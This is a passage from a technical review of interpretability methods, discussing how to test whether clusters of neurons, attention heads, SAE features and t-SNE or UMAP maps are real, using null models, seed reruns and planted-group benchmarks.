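The upstream measures are not as closely linked. In a purely linear network, input sensitivity would be GGᵀ, where G holds the derivatives with respect to the pixels, and covariance would be GΣGᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are strongly correlated, so the two can differ greatly. Agreement between upstream measures appeared only after training, which makes it better evidence of something learned. Training also slightly reduced the disagreement between upstream and downstream clusters.

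### Four failed predictions

Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would lower modularity by spreading functions over many neurons, that L2 would hardly affect it, that L1 would raise it, and that all eight measures would give similar results. All four predictions were wrong to some degree. Dropout raised Q the most, especially for upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. L2 also raised it, while L1 had a surprisingly weak effect.

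Dropout hardly changed the number of clusters. It raised Q by making neurons in the same cluster into near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can stand in when another is off. An artificial example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 64 neurons form four clusters of 16, with a similarity of 0.3 inside clusters and 0.1 between them. Then

Q = (15 × 0.3) / (15 × 0.3 + 48 × 0.1) − 1/4 ≈ 0.23

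If the similarity inside clusters rises to 0.9, Q rises to 0.49, even though no neuron changes cluster. Lange and colleagues therefore caution that the rise in Q has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense.

The number of clusters was also similar with and without training, usually between two and six for a layer of 64 neurons. Lange and colleagues attribute this to the digit images. But two other things that were the same for every network could also explain it: the architecture, and the search for high Q, which tends to merge small clusters because of the resolution limit.

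### Why two clusters gave a different result

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, pruned plain networks trained without L1 or L2 regularization were easier to divide into 12 clusters than their shuffled copies. To check whether this depended on using 12 clusters, Filan and colleagues trained new networks, varied the number of clusters (k) and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. The table shows the chance that a connection leaves its cluster (n-cut/k) for networks trained on digits, ten without dropout and ten with it.

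| Clusters (k) | No dropout: trained | No dropout: shuffled | Dropout: trained | Dropout: shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.2% | 0 of 20 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 51.1% | 46.0% | 51.0% | 17 of 20 |
| 7 | 65.1% | 67.3% | 60.3% | 67.3% | 20 of 20 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 74.0% | 66.9% | 74.2% | 20 of 20 |

Twenty networks trained on images of clothing showed a similar pattern, with none passing at k = 2 and at least 19 passing at each larger k tested. Filan and colleagues do not explain the pattern, but they conjecture that their results hold for any number of clusters that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons.

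A likely cause is that with k = 2 the algorithm simply cuts the network between two layers. Count the weight between two hidden layers as 1. There are about three times as many connections between the pixels and the first hidden layer, so if connections have the same average strength everywhere, their total weight is 3.06. Separating the pixels and the first hidden layer from everything after them would give

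n-cut = 1/(2 × 3.06 + 1) + 1/(2 × 2.04 + 1) ≈ 0.34

The measured values were 0.333 for the trained networks without dropout and 0.330 for their shuffles. Shuffling the weights within each layer doesn't change the layer's total weight, so this cut has the same score before and after shuffling, and the test can't distinguish a trained network from its shuffles.

With k = 4, the best partition that keeps every layer whole would have an n-cut of about 2.5. The measured value was 2.0, so the algorithm must have divided some layers, which makes the score depend on how weights are arranged inside them. If this explanation is right, the algorithm kept layers whole at k = 2, so the failure there is not evidence against groups of neurons.

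### Clustering predictions by their gradients

The choice of the number of clusters matters even more when the claim concerns their sizes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a language model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, such as facts or skills, called quanta. In their theory, a model learns the most useful quanta first, and the k-th quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). After learning the first n quanta, a model has a remaining error proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, error should fall with model size with the same exponent.

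Across six Pythia models, error fell with an exponent of about 0.083. The theory therefore predicts that the frequencies of the quanta fall with rank along a line of slope −1.083 on a log-log plot.

To look for quanta, Michaud and colleagues clustered individual predictions made by the smallest Pythia model. They chose 10,000 tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 90%, and left out those it could predict by copying an earlier phrase. For each token, they computed the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, excluding the embeddings and unembeddings. They scaled each gradient to length 1, converted the angle between each pair into a similarity from 0 to 1, and ran spectral clustering. They reasoned that two predictions that use the same part of the network should have similar gradients in that part.

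With k = 400, many but not all clusters looked coherent. One contained continuations of number sequences, where the next token varied, but most contained predictions of a single token. Michaud and colleagues read these by hand and judged that the predictions in a cluster usually had a common reason as well as a common answer. But calculating a gradient starts from the difference between the model's prediction and the correct token, so predictions of the same token will tend to have similar gradients even without a common reason. Clustering the tokens by identity alone would be a useful baseline.

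The theory doesn't predict how many quanta 10,000 tokens should contain, so Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering for many values of k, plotted cluster size against rank each time, and measured the slope along the outer edge of all the curves. The slope was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, describe the result as very roughly compatible with the predicted −1.08, and note that some curves don't look like clean power laws.

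This is weak support, because the theory predicts a slope only 0.08 steeper than −1, and the uncertainty of 0.2 is more than twice that. Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on a small network trained on 500 artificial subtasks, whose frequencies followed a slope of −1.4. The method gave about −1.1. If it flattened the slope in Pythia by a similar amount, the true slope there would be steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction.

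In simulated gradients with known groups, the slope of a single curve depended on k and on the range of ranks. The slope of the curves' outer edge was more reliable but still had errors of about 0.2. Michaud and colleagues call the method "neither very principled nor scalable" and say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. Spectral clustering can't test that assumption, because it would return 400 clusters even if skills blended into one another.

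### Nine ways to group the parts of a circuit

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines upstream and downstream similarity in one measure. It starts from an attribution graph, which traces how parts of a language model contributed to a particular output. Researchers usually group these parts by hand. ADAG clusters them automatically, and language models then write and score a description of each cluster.

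In the main experiments, the parts are neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, a neuron has one list of numbers for how much each input token contributed to its activation, and another for how much it contributed to each likely next token. Let a be the cosine similarity between two neurons' input lists and b the cosine similarity between their output lists, with negative values set to 0. The similarity of the neurons is

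S = average of 2ab/(a + b)

over the prompts where both appear. This is a harmonic mean, which is high only if both numbers are high. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 it gives 0.18, while the ordinary mean would give 0.5. The two loop detectors in the digit example would therefore have a low similarity.

Arora and colleagues choose the number of clusters, k, by hand, using 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for prompts that lead the model to give dangerous medical advice. For the capitals data, they compare nine combinations of similarity measure and clustering algorithm at k = 16 and k = 64. One of their scores is the silhouette. If a neuron's average distance is d₁ to its own cluster and d₂ to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (d₂ − d₁) divided by the larger of the two. The average over all neurons is at most 1, and higher values mean better separation.

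The table shows six of the nine combinations. "Size variation" is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. "Opposing pairs" is the share of within-cluster pairs whose members push every output score in opposite directions.

| Similarity and algorithm | Silhouette, k = 16 | Silhouette, k = 64 | Size variation, k = 64 | Opposing pairs, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised spectral (chosen) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
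| Mean with negatives set to 0, normalised spectral | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| Mean rescaled to 0–1, normalised spectral | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 1.5% |
| Mean with negatives set to 0, unnormalised spectral | 0.09 | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| k-means on both lists joined together | −0.06 | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |
| Ward's method on both lists joined together | −0.08 | −0.05 | 5.18 | 12.4% |

Arora and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because its clusters were balanced and hardly ever mixed opposing neurons, although other combinations had a better silhouette at both values of k. The combination with a silhouette of 0.27 has very uneven clusters, and a single huge cluster would be of little use to someone reading the circuit. The paper reports all three scores for all nine combinations, so readers can see this trade-off, which the silhouette alone would not show. The harmonic mean has an advantage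 on opposing pairs because it gives them a similarity of 0, but it still produced 11.7% opposing pairs at k = 64 with unnormalised spectral clustering.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the number of clusters, k. Of the three normalised versions, rescaling the mean to 0–1 gives the best silhouette score with 16 clusters and the worst with 64. An analyst who tested only one value of k could draw the wrong conclusion about which measure is better.

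None of these numbers shows that the neurons form separate groups. Points spread evenly along a line have no gap between them, yet cutting the line in half gives an average silhouette of 0.63. A silhouette of 0.19 should be compared with the score from the same procedure on data without groups. The table also gives each partition its own score, so two methods could score similarly and still group different neurons together. The ARI between their partitions would show how closely the groupings agree.

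### Clumps on a two-dimensional map

Many researchers look for clusters on a map made with t-SNE or UMAP, which place items with hundreds of dimensions on a flat page. Both try to keep neighbours together. In t-SNE, the chance that item i picks item j as a neighbour is proportional to

exp(−d²/2σᵢ²)

where d is the distance between them. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ so that each item has a certain effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which the analyst chooses. It then moves the points on the page until their similarities there, which fall off as 1/(1 + distance²), match the original ones as closely as it can manage. UMAP has a comparable setting, the number of neighbours.

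Bergam, Snoeck and Verma proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that a t-SNE map can show perfectly separated clusters when the data are almost unclustered. This can happen because adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the map. It multiplies all of an item's neighbour scores by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels when the algorithm turns the scores into probabilities.

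For example, if distances are 1 within each of two groups and 3 between them, every item has a silhouette of 0.67. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances makes the distances 31.64 within groups and 31.76 between them, so the silhouette falls to 0.004. The original and altered data sets have the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Bergam and colleagues produced such an "impostor" for a real data set of 2,638 cells, and its map was almost impossible to tell from the original map.

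The impostor still contains a trace of the groups because the order of the distances has not changed, and t-SNE exaggerates that trace. This can be helpful, because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE can then reveal real groups that the noise would otherwise hide. But when all the points are almost equally far apart, accidental differences can determine the map. Bergam and colleagues changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% or less and obtained very different maps. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same data.

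A map without clumps is not reliable evidence that clusters are absent, either. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated correctly. Adding one point at the overall mean destroyed this separation. In so many dimensions, most points are closer to the mean than to any other point, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of almost all the others. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shape of its clusters.

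t-SNE's settings can change the clusters it shows even when the data is simple. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) tested t-SNE on three well-separated groups of 50 points that were already two-dimensional. When the perplexity was too low, t-SNE broke each group into many small clumps. The best perplexity was 5 or 68, depending on how the score weighted denser and sparser clusters. Above the best value, the map began to place points from different groups next to each other.

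Making the map several times is useful but not enough. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some data sets, while on others the maps are extremely stable even though they fit noise. Changing the data is a stronger check. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) subsampled the data, added noise and duplicated outliers, and found that t-SNE generally preserved neighbourhoods better than UMAP but that both were sensitive to these changes.

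Analysts can also misuse a map after making it. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) warns against reading the distance between two clumps as the distance between the groups in the original data. It also describes analysts who run statistical tests on the results of dimensionality reduction, a form of the double dipping that makes a split bell curve look like two groups.

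### A map checked against the original measurements

Researchers can still use a map to find something worth testing. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a small language model with 16 attention heads. For each token in its context, they calculated one number per head, called a susceptibility, which describes how the prediction of that token is related to small changes in the head's weights. They then made UMAP maps of the susceptibilities at several points in training.

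At step 9,000, a cluster of spaces and line breaks had separated from the rest of the UMAP map. It stayed separate when Wang and colleagues raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125. They found that the cluster was mostly spaces that followed other spaces. By the end of training, it had rejoined the main body as a fin, with the longest runs of spaces generally at its outer edge. The average susceptibilities also changed with the number of preceding spaces. This is better evidence that the model treats these tokens differently, because it doesn't depend on UMAP.

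The final map looks more like a continuum than a separate group, since the tokens are arranged by the length of the run. An analyst who saw only the map from step 9,000 might have reported a distinct category of token. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusions to large-scale patterns and warn that UMAP distorts global distances and makes data look more evenly dense than they are.

### Reporting a sweep

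Some studies choose the settings that make the clusters look clearest. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) compared UMAP and t-SNE settings to maximise differences, and chose the t-SNE perplexity partly by silhouette score. This is a reasonable way to make a readable plot, but the resulting silhouette score is not fair evidence of separation because the analyst chose the settings partly to raise it.

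The risk grows with the number of settings. If 20 independent settings each have a 5% chance of passing a test on data without groups, at least one will pass 64% of the time. Settings applied to the same data are usually correlated, so the true figure is often lower, but it is hard to calculate. A null model can account for this if the analyst repeats the entire sweep on each null data set:

1. List the similarity measures, algorithms and values of k before looking at the results.
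2. Run all of them on the real data and on each null data set.
3. Express each score as the number of standard deviations by which it beats the null scores for the same setting, since raw scores at different k are not comparable.
4. Take the best of these numbers from the real data and compare it with the best from each null data set.

With 99 null data sets, the best result from the real data would have to beat the best result from every null data set to reach p = 0.01. This comparison corrects for choosing the best setting, but it doesn't establish that the other settings give the same clusters. To show that, the report needs the full table of scores and the ARI or AMI between the partitions, including those that look bad.

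It also helps to report how often each pair of items shares a cluster across the sweep. If the groups are clearly separated and the range of k is suitable, most pairs will be together almost always or almost never. The pattern is different for a continuum, such as points spread around a circle. If an analyst cuts the circle into four equal arcs at random rotations, two points separated by a twentieth of the circumference share an arc 80% of the time, and two points separated by a tenth share one 60% of the time. The percentage falls steadily with distance, without the sharp drop that a gap would produce.

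Averaging over the sweep makes sense only for choices that are arbitrary for the claim, such as 10 clusters instead of 12. Upstream and downstream measures describe different properties of a neuron, so their results shouldn't be averaged. A researcher who wants to know which neurons respond to the same images should choose an upstream measure in advance and report the clusters as groups of neurons that respond to the same images. If the downstream clusters differ, that result still holds, but calling a group a module that does one job would need separate evidence.

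## Repeating the analysis with new random seeds

Clusters can depend on chance as well as on the analyst's choice of settings, and repeating the analysis with only the seed changed shows how much they depend on chance. Random numbers can enter when the algorithm searches for a partition, when the network trains and, if the items are SAE features, when the SAE trains. Repeating each of these stages with a new seed tests something different.

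| What the analyst repeats | What stays the same | What the repetition tests |
|---|---|---|
| The clustering algorithm | The network and the similarities | Whether the search settles on one partition |
| The network's training | The architecture, the training data and the analysis | Whether other networks of the same kind have the same clusters |
| The SAE's training | The network and its activations | Whether the clusters depend on one way of dividing activations into features |

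Some of these results are harder to compare than others, because ARI needs two partitions of the same items. Heads and neurons stay the same if only the clustering algorithm runs again, and images stay the same whichever network processes them. But head 3 of one trained network has no inherent correspondence to head 3 of another, and SAE features have no fixed identity across training runs either. An analyst has to match such items across runs before comparing their clusters, and some may have no match.

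### Rerunning the algorithm on one network

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, maps the possible connections between the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small from the weights alone. As in *Transformer Connectomics*, the strength of a connection depends on the matrices for what the earlier head writes (W) and what the later head reads (R):

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. C is high when the later head reads mostly from directions that the earlier one writes to. There are three ways for one head to feed another, which gives 28,512 possible connections. Wang kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their type and for the number of layers they cross. In the resulting graph, 133 of the heads are connected to one another, directly or indirectly, by 717 links.

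Louvain divided these heads into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19, with a modularity of 0.283. Wang then reran Louvain with nine more seeds. Nine of the ten partitions had five communities and one had six. The ARI between the first partition and the others averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67. If the communities keep roughly the same sizes, an ARI of 0.84 means that about 87% of pairs of heads that shared a community in the first run also share one in the rerun, and 0.67 means about 74%. Splitting the largest community in half and changing nothing else would lower the ARI only to 0.86, so many heads must have changed communities in the rerun that scored 0.67.

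Some groups of heads were more stable across runs than the partition as a whole. Induction heads continue a repeated phrase by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. The five induction heads shared a community in all ten runs. If heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, all five would end up together about once in 440 times. The ten runs are not independent evidence, because they all search the same graph. Two of the three name-mover heads, which help GPT-2 complete a sentence with the right name, joined the induction heads every time, and the third never did. It is therefore safer to claim that the induction heads belong together than to claim that all 30 heads in their community do.

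The modularity score of 0.283 is hardly evidence of communities, because the best modularity for a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 links is about 0.27 by the formula of Guimerà and colleagues, if we ignore the strengths of the links. The agreement between the reruns is better evidence. Random graphs tend to have many very different partitions with nearly the same score, so reruns on them should agree much less than these did. We could measure how much less by repeating the ten runs on graphs whose links are randomly rewired while each node keeps its number of links.

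Agreement between reruns is only a minimum requirement, because reruns repeat the search and keep every earlier step fixed. When Wang used the ordinary mean and standard deviation to judge which connections were unusually strong, instead of measures that resist extreme values, 61% of the links disappeared. Rerunning Louvain with new seeds could not have shown how much the links depended on that choice. Some algorithms, such as Ward's method, make no random choices, so their reruns have an ARI of 1 on any data, including pure noise.

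### Retraining the network

Nguyen and Kornblith used Ward's method, which is deterministic, so the differences they found between runs came from the networks. Their images came from BREEDS, a part of ImageNet arranged in a hierarchy. One BREEDS dataset has 13 broad classes, such as birds and furniture, with four subclasses in each. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks to name only the broad class. They then clustered held-out images by their activations in a layer, separately for each broad class.

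They repeated this for three training runs of each design. At every layer, they measured the AMI between the clusters and the true subclasses, and the ARI between the clusters of different runs. The AMI curves for the three runs were very similar. The ARI, which the paper plots without listing the values, was "relatively low" at most layers.

These results are compatible because imperfect clusterings can be equally good but make different mistakes. Suppose there are four equally common subclasses. Each run puts a fraction *a* of the images into the right cluster and assigns the rest at random among all four clusters. With many images, the ARI between a run and the true subclasses is *a*². If the runs randomly assign different images, the ARI between two runs is *a*⁴. For *a* = 0.55, about 66% of images end up in the right cluster, including those assigned there by chance. Each run then has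 an ARI of 0.30 with the true subclasses, but two runs have an ARI of only 0.09 with each other.

The clusters in these networks were far from a perfect match for the subclasses. In an initial comparison using VGG-16, only about 37% of images belonged to the most common subclass in their cluster, and the minimum possible is 25%. We should therefore expect low agreement between runs if the subclasses are the main thing the clusterings have in common.

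By the same reasoning, if the ARI between runs is well above the square of their ARI with the true categories, the runs share some other structure. The early layers of VGG-16 may be an example. On the ordinary datasets, its runs tended to agree most at the first convolutional layer, although the match with the subclasses generally improved with depth. Early layers mostly respond to simple properties such as colours and edges, so separate networks could agree on a cluster of greenish pictures that has little to do with the subclasses.

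Comparing only corresponding layers can miss agreement between runs. In ResNet-50, clusters from one layer sometimes matched those from a nearby layer of another run better than those from that run's corresponding layer.

Agreement was much higher when Nguyen and Kornblith reassigned the subclasses to broad classes at random, so that a class could contain both a bird and a chair. In the last few layers, the clusters matched the subclasses better and recurred across runs. They suggest that when the subclasses of a class have little in common, the simplest solution for a network is to learn separate features for each. This result is also a check on the method, since the same procedure gave repeatable clusters when the groups were easier to tell apart.

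### Fitting the same brain cells again

Models of the visual cortex let researchers compare clusters across training runs without having to match neurons, because the neurons are real cells. Neuroscientists record how the cells respond to images and train a network to predict the responses. One part of the network, shared by all the cells, turns an image into a set of features. Each cell has its own list of weights for combining those features, and researchers cluster these lists to look for types of cell. Retraining the model produces new lists for the same cells, so researchers can calculate the ARI between the old and new clusters directly.

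In *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024) used recordings from seven mice. They trained each version of their model from three different sets of starting weights and clustered the lists by k-means, with k from 5 to 100. They expected the lists to differ between seeds because the shared part of the model usually provides more features than the predictions need. Quite different lists can then describe nearly the same response, and the seed determines which one the model learns.

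Two changes made the clusters more consistent: a penalty on large weights whose strength adapts to each cell, and the step-by-step removal of features, which halved their number without making the predictions worse. Turishcheva and colleagues still conclude that an objective list of cell types would require new architectures or training methods.

Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, tried such a method. They judged that the earlier ARI scores were too low to support claims of distinct cell types, and added a clustering term to the training objective:

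total error = prediction error + β × clustering error

The clustering error is high when many cells lie between clusters, and β sets how much weight this error gets. The positions and widths of the clusters adjust during training. Nellen and colleagues treat the method as a test of whether distinct types of cell exist. If they do, pushing the model towards clusters should make the clusters more consistent or improve the predictions.

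Nellen and colleagues first tried it on the marmoset retina, which is known to have distinct cell types. The clusters from different seeds had an average ARI of 0.96 and matched the known types almost perfectly. In the mouse visual cortex, the ARI was about twice as high as without the clustering term, but it had no clear peak at any number of clusters from 5 to 60. As β increased, t-SNE maps showed increasingly distinct clumps. But above a certain value, the predictions got worse and the ARI stopped improving, which suggests that the training was erasing real differences between cells. They conclude that the mouse cells probably form a continuum.

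The missing peak fits that conclusion, since the expected ARI also rises steadily with k for points spread evenly around a circle. But types nested inside broader types could also blur a peak. The doubled ARI is weaker evidence, because the training now rewards clusters directly. Applying the same method to simulated cells that vary continuously would show how much the method raises the ARI when there are no types to find.

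### How often an SAE feature comes back

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this separately for each feature. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. All the SAEs received the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

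Two features count as a match if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7. A feature's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match for it. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if this share is at most 5%, and stable if it is at least 95%. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75.

Random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.7 almost never arises by chance. But that threshold allows angles of up to 46 degrees, so two matching features can still differ considerably. The large number of SAEs also matters. With only four, a feature that reappears half the time has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three of the others, and an analyst could mistake it for a stable one.

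The shares of stable and unstable features depend on the type of SAE. The table shows results for the same layer of GPT-2. An L1 penalty discourages activity in general, TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Features active | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
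| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The paper elsewhere reports 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable features for what appears to be the same TopK setting with 64 active features, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. The larger differences show that stability depends on the SAE as well as on GPT-2. An analyst can get more stable features by choosing an SAE that reconstructs the activations less well.

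Stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. Switching off a set of them damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable features. Stable features are active only about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so the difference in frequency does not explain the greater damage.

A language model also described the two kinds of features differently. Its descriptions of unstable features mentioned a "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Its descriptions of stable features mentioned a "phrase" 32.0% of the time, compared with 4.1% for unstable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions.

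### Different features in the same subspace

Two SAEs can have different features and still represent the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They made 100 true features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. They then trained several SAEs on these activations with different seeds.

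The SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly every time. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly. A few directions are enough to reach any point in a plane, so many different sets of directions reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. The SAEs recovered the plane itself much more reliably than expected by chance.

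K-means partly recovered the true features in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues took the activations for which exactly one unstable feature was active and subtracted everything else that the SAE had reconstructed. The remainders should gather around the 20 true features. The researchers grouped them into 20 clusters and replaced the unstable directions with the cluster centres, which substantially improved the match with the true features. They describe this as a diagnostic rather than a practical method, because it requires knowing how many features lie in the plane.

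The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. The unstable features of one SAE spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also account well for the unstable features of another. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because any 500-dimensional subspace contains on average 65% of the squared length of a random direction.

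In a second, more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE, then applied it to another. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it found with the share of its detections that were correct, was about 0.7 in both SAEs. Calling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. Unstable features therefore lie in a recognisable region that recurs across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues note that the artificial example shows one way instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises that way.

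### When more data helps

Instability can also come from insufficient training. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features fell early in training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with those of an SAE trained on 500 million.

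An SAE uses one direction to compute a feature's strength and another to rebuild the activation. Ghosh and colleagues paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once for each kind of direction. A feature has a consistent counterpart if it has the same partner in both pairings, and a strict match if the two features' cosine similarity is also above 0.7 for both kinds of direction. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a consistent counterpart rose from 67% at 5 million tokens to 83% at 50 million, and the share with a strict match rose from 2% to 29%. Reconstruction was already close to that of the large SAE at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not imply that the features have settled.

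A feature's consistent counterpart in another SAE can be a poor match in meaning. In one example, a feature for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. By contrast, in a pair with very similar directions, both features responded to comparative adjectives.

These figures probably understate the effect of a new seed. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, such as 2782. That would hardly ever happen by chance, so the SAEs seem to have started from the same random weights. SAEs with different starting weights would presumably agree less.

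Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs will converge on the same features as their training data grows, if four conditions hold. The SAEs must minimise the same objective, their samples must represent the same distribution, training must come close to the best solution, and every best solution must contain the same features. The last condition appears to fail for features that share a plane, in which case more data would not make the SAEs agree on those features. This may be why instability on GPT-2 levelled off instead of disappearing.

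### Clusters built on features that may not come back

This uncertainty also affects any clustering of SAE features. If features reappear independently with an average probability of 0.75, both members of a random pair have a match in another SAE about 56% of the time. An analyst can calculate the ARI for the matched features, but this leaves out the other 44% of pairs. The result is also likely to be too favourable, because the matched features are the more stable ones. The analyst should therefore report the share of features with a match alongside the ARI.

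Small clusters are more fragile than large ones. If four features each have an independent 75% chance of reappearing, all four will reappear only 32% of the time. A division of thousands of features into two lobes could survive the loss of many of them. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer where Li, Michaud and colleagues found their lobes, had only 1.3% unstable features. This makes it plausible that the lobes would recur with a new seed, though the figure measures the stability of individual features, not of the lobes.

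A cluster can also be more reproducible than its members. Suppose a model represents the days of the week in a plane, and one SAE covers the plane with five features and another with seven. Few of these features may match individually, but the cluster of five spans the same plane as the cluster of seven. The analyst can measure how much of each direction in one cluster lies within the span of the other and compare the result with that for random clusters of the same sizes. Finer divisions of the cluster, such as weekdays against weekends, could still depend on where each SAE happened to place its directions.

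The analyst can also compare how the clusters from each SAE group the same texts, which avoids matching features. The analyst assigns each text to the cluster with the largest share of active features, does the same with the second SAE, and calculates the ARI between the two partitions of the texts. This method suits large clusters such as lobes and, like the lobes themselves, needs a baseline that accounts for the topics of the texts.

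Analysts can also try to remove the unstable features before clustering. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Clusters of the new SAE's features should be easier to reproduce. But this selection removes many features for word fragments, so a cluster of such features could disappear even if the network contains it.

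### Why recurrence and reality can come apart

Repeated runs share an architecture, a dataset and a method of analysis, so any grouping that these impose will appear in every run. For example, spectral clustering with k = 2 would probably split every retrained digit network between the same two layers, just as k-means always divides a line of evenly spaced points in the same places.

A useful baseline for the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between retrained networks is the ARI between untrained networks with random weights. Random layers preserve some of the similarity between images, so the same images may cluster together even in two untrained networks. If the ARI is no higher for the trained networks, it is not evidence that the clusters reflect anything learned in training.

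A low ARI can also occur when the groups are real. Suppose the data contain four equal, well-separated groups and the analyst asks for three clusters. Each run then has to merge two of the groups. If two runs merge different pairs, their ARI is only 0.47, even though neither run split a group. The analyst could find the four groups by checking which items stay together in every run.

Networks can solve a task in more than one way, so a cluster that appears in only half of the training runs may still be a real part of the networks that have it. A hospital that uses one particular X-ray network needs to know whether that network groups patients by their chest drains, regardless of what a retrained copy would do. Rerunning the clustering on the same network can help answer this question without any retraining. Retraining is necessary when the claim is about a kind of network, for example that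 image classifiers generally form such a cluster.

Unlike the network's own seed, an SAE's seed changes only the tool used to study the network. A claim that the network contains a certain group of features should therefore still hold when a second SAE is trained on the same network with a new seed, at least for the subspace that the group spans.

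## Tests on models and data with known groups

Repeating an analysis shows whether a grouping recurs, but a method can make the same mistake every time. To check whether a grouping is right, researchers need a case where they already know the answer. They can build groups into a model or dataset, run the clustering method without revealing them, and score how well the result matches the known groups, using ARI or a similar measure.

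A test with planted groups can go wrong in two ways. First, groups in the data may not become groups in the network. In the "halves" datasets, for instance, nothing forced a network to use separate neurons for the two digits. Second, the planted groups may differ from those in real models in a way that favours one method over another.

### Splitting a network's weights into parts

One recent test comes from parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights instead of its neurons or activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

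W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each term is a subcomponent, which reads one direction (v) of the layer's input and writes to one direction (u) of its output. A learned function gives every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each input. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalizes changes in the network's output. Removing some or all of a subcomponent with an importance of 0 should therefore have little effect on the output. Another penalty pushes the importances down, so that only a few subcomponents count as necessary for any one input.

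A mechanism, meaning a part of the network that does one job, may consist of several subcomponents in different layers, so the analyst has to cluster them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this by co-activation. Their algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and tends to merge groups when this shortens a description of which groups each input needs. For two equally common subcomponents, merging shortens the description if

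α < c/(1 − c) × log₂(k)/2

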